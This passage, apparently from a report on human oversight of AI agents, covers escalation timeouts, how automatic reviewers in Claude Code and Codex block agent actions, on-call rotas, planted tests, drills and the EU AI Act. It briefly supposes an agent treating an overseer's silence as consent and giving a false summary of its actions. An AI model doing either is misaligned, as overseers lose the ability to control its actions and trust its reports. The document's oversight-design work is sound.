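The deadline and what happens if nobody answers should determine a request's urgency grade. If the agent chooses the grade freely, it may mark everything as urgent, and Anthropic's engineers already complain that agents raise trivial and urgent matters alike. A simple rule is to wake someone only if the expected harm from waiting until the next working day is greater than the harm of waking them. The team can then check each month how many of the requests that woke someone could have waited.

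Under this rule, the message about the old records shouldn't wake the engineer if a day's delay would do the shop little harm. The 5 a.m. deadline applied only to that night's run. With a safe fallback, the engineer can answer at 9 a.m., when they are fully awake and can phone accounts.

### What current products do

In applications built on Claude, an approval request can stay pending indefinitely if nobody answers, according to Anthropic's *User input*. The program can shut down and resume later from the saved session, so it can wait overnight without a live connection. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also pauses its turn until it gets a response to an approval request.

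When Claude Code asks a clarifying question, it waits for an answer by default, but Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes an optional timer of one, five or ten minutes. When the timer runs out, Claude Code submits any options the user has already selected. Earlier versions continued without an answer by default. Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (2026) explains that questions in Codex can also have a timer, after which Codex may proceed without an answer.

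It is reasonable for the agent to proceed when a timer runs out on a question about layout, but Mercer is right that it should never treat silence as consent to something destructive. Even for harmless questions, it shouldn't treat a half-finished selection as an answer. The log should record that the timer ran out, so that readers don't think the overseer made the choice.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, waits up to ten minutes for some approvals and then reports the action as failed. Treating silence as refusal is safer than treating it as consent. But an agent that sees only a failure may mistake it for a technical fault and try again, so the message should make clear that nobody answered.

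Products also need a rule for when an automatic reviewer keeps blocking the agent. *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe these:

| Event | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer blocks one action | The user gets a notification and can approve a retry | The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask |
| The reviewer blocks repeatedly | After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user | After three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |
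| The reviewer gives no verdict | Claude Code denies the action | Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe |

When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask about a blocked action. If so, the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working. Claude Code also has a mode for unattended jobs that refuses anything that would need approval, including clarifying questions, so the session never waits.

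These rules leave an overnight job in different states by morning. Codex may have stopped at 11 p.m. after three refusals, which wastes the night but is easy to notice. An unattended Claude Code run may have continued until 5 a.m. and produced something that looks finished but lacks a step. Before relying on the result, its overseer should ask for a list of the actions that didn't run.

### When good fallbacks make people less ready

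Good fallbacks may make overseers less available, because they give people less reason to stand by. In the earlier example, where an hour of standing by costs $60, a fallback that cuts the loss per unanswered request from $40 to $10 raises the break-even point for standing by from 1.5 requests an hour to six. An overseer who sees that nothing bad happens when they ignore a request will probably ignore more of them.

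This is often a good trade. Of the ten night-time requests a month, seven moved to the day and three remained. Even if the engineer then stopped answering at night, 4.4 requests a month would fail, down from 5.8.

It is a bad trade if a few requests have no good fallback and people ignore those too. Suppose 95% of requests cost $40 when unanswered and 5% cost $2,000. With availability at 0.42, the average loss is about $80 per request. A fallback then cuts the $40 to $10 but does nothing for the expensive 5%:

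| After adding the fallback | Average loss per request |
|---|---|
| Availability stays at 0.42 for all requests | $64 |
| Availability falls to 0.2 for all requests | $88 |
| Availability falls to 0.2, but stays at 0.42 for the expensive 5% | $66 |

In the second case, the fallback has made things worse. With these numbers, that happens whenever availability falls below about 0.27. Nobody has measured how far availability falls when a fallback makes most requests harmless, so a designer can't assume that it stays above such a threshold.

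The third case keeps nearly all the benefit, but it requires people to respond differently to high-stakes requests. Those requests should trigger an alarm that nothing else uses and go to someone who is paid to answer. The designer also has to know which requests are high-stakes, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may misclassify one.

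## Keeping overseers ready and testing that they are

Some high-stakes requests have no good fallback, so somebody must be ready to answer them. An employer can pay people to stand by, plant test cases, give them back some of the manual work, or run drills and briefings. Nobody appears to have measured how well any of these works for people who hear from an AI agent once a week. The best evidence comes from airports, laboratories and on-call engineering.

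### Rotas and paid waiting

A duty rota deals with absence by naming one person who must answer at each hour and a second who gets the request if the first doesn't acknowledge it within a set time. Waymo's paid assistants and Google's on-call engineers show that such a rota can work, though neither company has compared paid standby with unpaid standby.

The main cost of an on-call rota is pay. If an engineer is paid $5 an hour to carry the phone during the 128 hours a week outside a 40-hour working week, the rota costs $640 a week. If one escalation a week arrives in those hours and the rota raises availability from 0.42 to 0.85, it pays for itself when an unanswered request costs more than about $1,500. If a second person at the same rate raises availability only from 0.85 to 0.93, adding them is worthwhile only when an unanswered request costs more than $8,000.

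The second person also helps less if one event can stop both from answering. If each misses one request in ten for unrelated reasons, 99% of requests reach at least one of them. If half of each person's misses happen because their shared paging service fails, the figure is about 95%. The two should therefore get their alerts through different services.

The employer should pay overseers for the time they spend waiting, because paying per answer would reward quick approvals, and overseers would earn less as the agents improved. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to keep oversight away from anyone who benefits from an approval. The engineer at the online shop wants the database move finished, so a colleague might judge the deletion more impartially, though the colleague would know less about the job.

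Overseers who are paid to be present can still find the work unengaging. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether it mattered.

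Another option is for the agent to work only while somebody is there. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. This keeps the person there during those steps, but it gives up most of the time that autonomy would have saved.

### Planted test cases

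Airport screeners look for bombs and guns that they almost never see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and gives the airport a record of how many planted items they find.

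An overseer's catch rate on planted requests is informative, but it may overstate how many real ones they catch. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, but hit rates were higher for planted images than in the covert tests, where they averaged 79%, probably partly because some planted images look artificial.

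It is less clear that planted cases make people better at the task. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say no target was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Planting extra targets could therefore lead people to find more simply because they are readier to say yes, which also produces more false alarms.

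Chen and Howe (2016) found roughly this in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which used simulated images and volunteers. They compared having two people read each image with having one person read it among many planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity stayed about the same. They advised against a clinical trial, but they cite studies in which short bursts of frequent targets improved the sensitivity of baggage screeners and of specialists looking for cervical cancer.

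Planted cases may be worth using even if they cause more false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and planted cases raise the share of dangerous requests the overseer refuses from 50% to 70% and the share of safe ones from 5% to 10%. The overseer then stops two more dangerous requests and wrongly refuses about 50 more safe ones. If each wrong refusal costs $5, the planted cases are worthwhile if a dangerous request does more than about $125 of damage.

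It is unclear how long any benefit lasts. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials. A coder might get a few dozen requests in an hour, but the overseer of an agent that escalates once a week would take most of a year to get that many. The experiments don't show whether the effect would last that long.

Caruso and colleagues also found that people shifted further towards answering "no target" when they got feedback after every trial, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Telling an overseer each time an approval proved safe might therefore make them less inclined to refuse, but the tutors wanted to know what their work achieved. A reasonable compromise is to report the result of every planted case and of any real decision with notable consequences.

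### Whether tests use up attention

Artificial escalations use up the attention they are supposed to protect, which is a serious problem for a busy overseer who may already have approval fatigue. Someone who gets 200 requests a day would need about six planted ones to match the 2.9% rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Before planting any, the employer should remove at least as many needless requests.

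For an overseer who hears from an agent once a week, two tests a month might take 40 minutes and would also provide practice. Tests at night interrupt sleep, so they should be few and count as working time.

Overseers may also learn to expect tests. If two of the six requests an overseer receives in a month are tests, they may suspect a test whenever a request looks strange. This suspicion is harmless if it makes them more careful, but harmful if they answer casually because they think nothing is at stake. A test should therefore look like a real request and require the same work, and the overseer should be told it was a test only after answering. Approving a test must not affect real data.

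Learning that a request was not a test can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image, and they give this as one reason to continue covert tests. An overseer who refuses a request and then learns that it was real should still investigate it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores instead of their judgement. The screeners knew the airport was monitoring them with planted images. Overseers should likewise know that tests happen, but not when. The employer should use the results to judge the oversight arrangement, not to set anyone's pay.

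The objection is a good reason not to send constant artificial requests just to keep people alert, since the evidence that this improves judgement is weak. It is less persuasive against occasional tests, because when an agent rarely escalates, its employer has few other ways to find out whether anyone would answer well.

### Returning to manual work

Briefly doing the work by hand can improve monitoring afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people watch an automated engine display in a flight simulation while they steered and managed fuel, over three 30-minute sessions. After 40 minutes, when people were detecting few of the automation's failures, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. A second group did so only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. Once the automation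 resumed, both groups detected significantly more failures than before.

The second method interrupts fewer people, because those who are monitoring well can carry on with other work. Only 40 minutes of the experiment remained after the manual period, so it can't show whether the benefit of either method lasts overnight. The task was also continuous monitoring, whereas an overseer usually has to respond to a request.

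An engineer might apply this by moving one batch of records by hand before leaving the agent to do the rest. This would show the engineer what the records look like and which ones cause trouble, shortly before the agent might escalate a problem. It would also take the engineer's time, and the engineer might make mistakes that the agent would have avoided.

Maintaining skill over months requires a different schedule. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. The ten-minute experiment doesn't test this proposal. A team could start with the tasks its members would have to take over in an emergency, since practising everything the agent does would cancel much of the benefit of using it.

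### Drills and briefings

A drill lets people practise a rare decision without risking real data. The employer could recreate an old escalation on a copy of the database and time the overseer as they investigate, decide and carry out the decision. This would also reveal practical obstacles, such as an expired password or a missing permission. Most of the work is in preparing a realistic copy.

Google has not published a measure of how much its drills help on-call engineers. Drills should vary the problem so that people can't expect the same fault, as the nuclear crews could. In some drills, the right response should be to do nothing.

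Short briefings are meant to help an overseer regain context faster. Process operators used to come in before their shift for the same purpose. A five-minute briefing on an agent's work could cover what the agent has finished, what it will do next, and which irreversible steps are coming. The overseer should then say what is most likely to go wrong and what they would do about it, because reading a summary is as passive as watching a screen.

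Daily briefings take a total of 25 minutes over a working week. If the agent escalates once a week and the briefings cut the time needed to understand the context from 25 minutes to five, they save only 20 minutes. They are worth having only if those 20 minutes could decide whether an answer meets its deadline. For an overnight job, one briefing before the engineer goes home would probably provide most of the benefit.

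### Which proposals have evidence

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues published the broadest set of proposals for keeping overseers capable. It covers the design of requests, monitoring of overseers, training, working hours and the division of roles. They did no new experiment, but other research has tested some similar measures, mostly in other settings:

| Proposal | Most relevant test | What it supports |
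|---|---|---|
| Run automatic checks before human review | Anthropic's trial of permission prompts | A good check can catch far more dangerous commands than people do |
| Plant known errors | Airport screening and visual search | They measure performance, but may not improve judgement |
| Do some work without AI | Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation | Monitoring improves for a short time |
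| Watch for signs of careless review, such as rising approval rates | Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers | Such changes are measurable, but nobody has shown that acting on them helps |
| Track whether overseers seek more evidence when stakes rise | None; a new proposal | Unknown |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as overseers tire | None; a new proposal | Unknown |
| Use breaks, shifts and separate roles | No direct test with agents' overseers | Plausible from other work |

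Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it can't sway them. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so an employer might have to require this step for the few decisions that justify it.

Breaks, rotation, role separation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. This is a good reason to try them first, because a tired overseer may not notice their own fatigue.

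The proposal to let a missed planted error trigger a break or retraining should require a pattern of misses before retraining, though one miss could justify a break. Even an overseer who catches 90% of planted errors has a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a team receives 30 unannounced tests and gives 24 good answers in time. Its estimated availability is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%. More tests narrow the range slowly:

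| Tests | Good answers in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |

If each person gets two tests a month, a team of six would need two and a half months to complete 30. Each member would have answered only five, so the result would describe the team as a whole.

Comparing individual overseers takes far more tests. In Buser and colleagues' data, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when results have consequences for someone, and reaching that took 214 images on average. An overseer who got two tests a month would need almost nine years to answer 214.

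A team can also score well overall while doing poorly on dangerous requests, which it should refuse. Suppose ten of the 30 requests are dangerous, and the team refuses six of them and handles 18 of the other 20 well. It scores 80% overall but only 60% on the dangerous requests, with an interval from 31% to 83%. The employer should therefore set a separate standard for dangerous requests, and include more of them in the test if they matter most. If they are rarer in real work than in the test, the employer should also adjust the overall score to match the real mix.

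### An acceptance test

Before relying on an oversight arrangement, an organisation can test it over about three months. Somebody outside the team should choose the times and write down the pass marks beforehand, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results. The marks below are examples:

| What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Sends 30 unannounced escalations, 20 of them at night, at weekends or during holidays, and ten that deserve refusal | At least 24 good answers in time, including at least eight correct refusals |
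| Simulates one surge, with 40 requests in five minutes from the same invented fault | Somebody identifies the common cause within 15 minutes, and every urgent request gets a good answer before its deadline |
| Arranges for the first person on the rota to ignore one request | The second person gives a good answer before the deadline |
| Arranges for both people to ignore another request | The agent reaches its planned fallback without doing harm |

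The team with 24 good answers but six correct refusals would fail the first part. If the failures were mostly late answers at night, the team could change the rota. If people answered in time but approved dangerous requests, it would need better requests, more training or an automatic check.

A team can reach a pass mark of 24 out of 30 even if its true availability is below 80%. If tests are independent, a team whose true availability is 90% passes 97% of the time, one at 80% passes 61% of the time, one at 70% passes 16% of the time, and one at 60% passes about 2% of the time. An organisation that can't tolerate availability below 80% needs a higher pass mark or more tests.

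The surge test should run on a copy of the system, with enough people standing by to answer any real requests. One surge can reveal a missing permission or a display that can't group requests, but it can't show how often the team would cope. The organisation should repeat the whole test when it substantially changes the agents, their permissions or the rota.

### Records for an auditor

Approval records alone can't show that an arrangement works, because they leave out requests that nobody answered and decisions that never reached a person. An auditor should ask to see:

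- **The full escalation log**, including unanswered requests, and the information the overseer had for each decision.
- **The rota**, with both names for each hour, the pay for waiting and the number of agents each person covered. The auditor can compare this with who actually answered.
- **All test results**, with the pass marks, the date someone set them, and what the team changed after a failure.
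- **Decisions made without a person**, with results from a random sample that somebody reviewed later.
- **Changes to permissions**, including who turned requests off and why.
- **Practice**, including each overseer's last drill and the last time they did the work by hand.
- **Fallbacks**, including what the agent did each time nobody answered, and any harm that followed.

The auditor should also compare the agent's account of a few escalations with its raw action log. If an overseer made a sensible decision based on a false summary, retraining the overseer won't fix the problem.

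### What law and guidance require

The EU AI Act's two main articles on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also generally keep the system logs they control for at least six months.

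Neither article sets a general response time or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. The closest thing to a staffing rule is in Article 14, which requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 also requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight isn't effective if nobody answers in time, but the Act leaves the organisation to work out how quickly someone must answer.

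These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A coding agent that moves a shop's order records would probably not be high-risk, so neither article of the Act would cover it.

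In the Singapore Consensus, which is guidance for research and practice without legal force, Bengio and colleagues recommend human decisions at defined points, with more oversight for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. They let deployers choose among approval, monitoring, batch review and AI assistance, and they set no response time or staffing level. They also cite a finding in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users an incentive to provide less of it.

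The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that rules should require people to demonstrate that they can override a system, since a reviewer's presence proves little. Until a law requires this, an organisation can use its own policy or supplier contract to set a response time, a named second person and a regular acceptance test.
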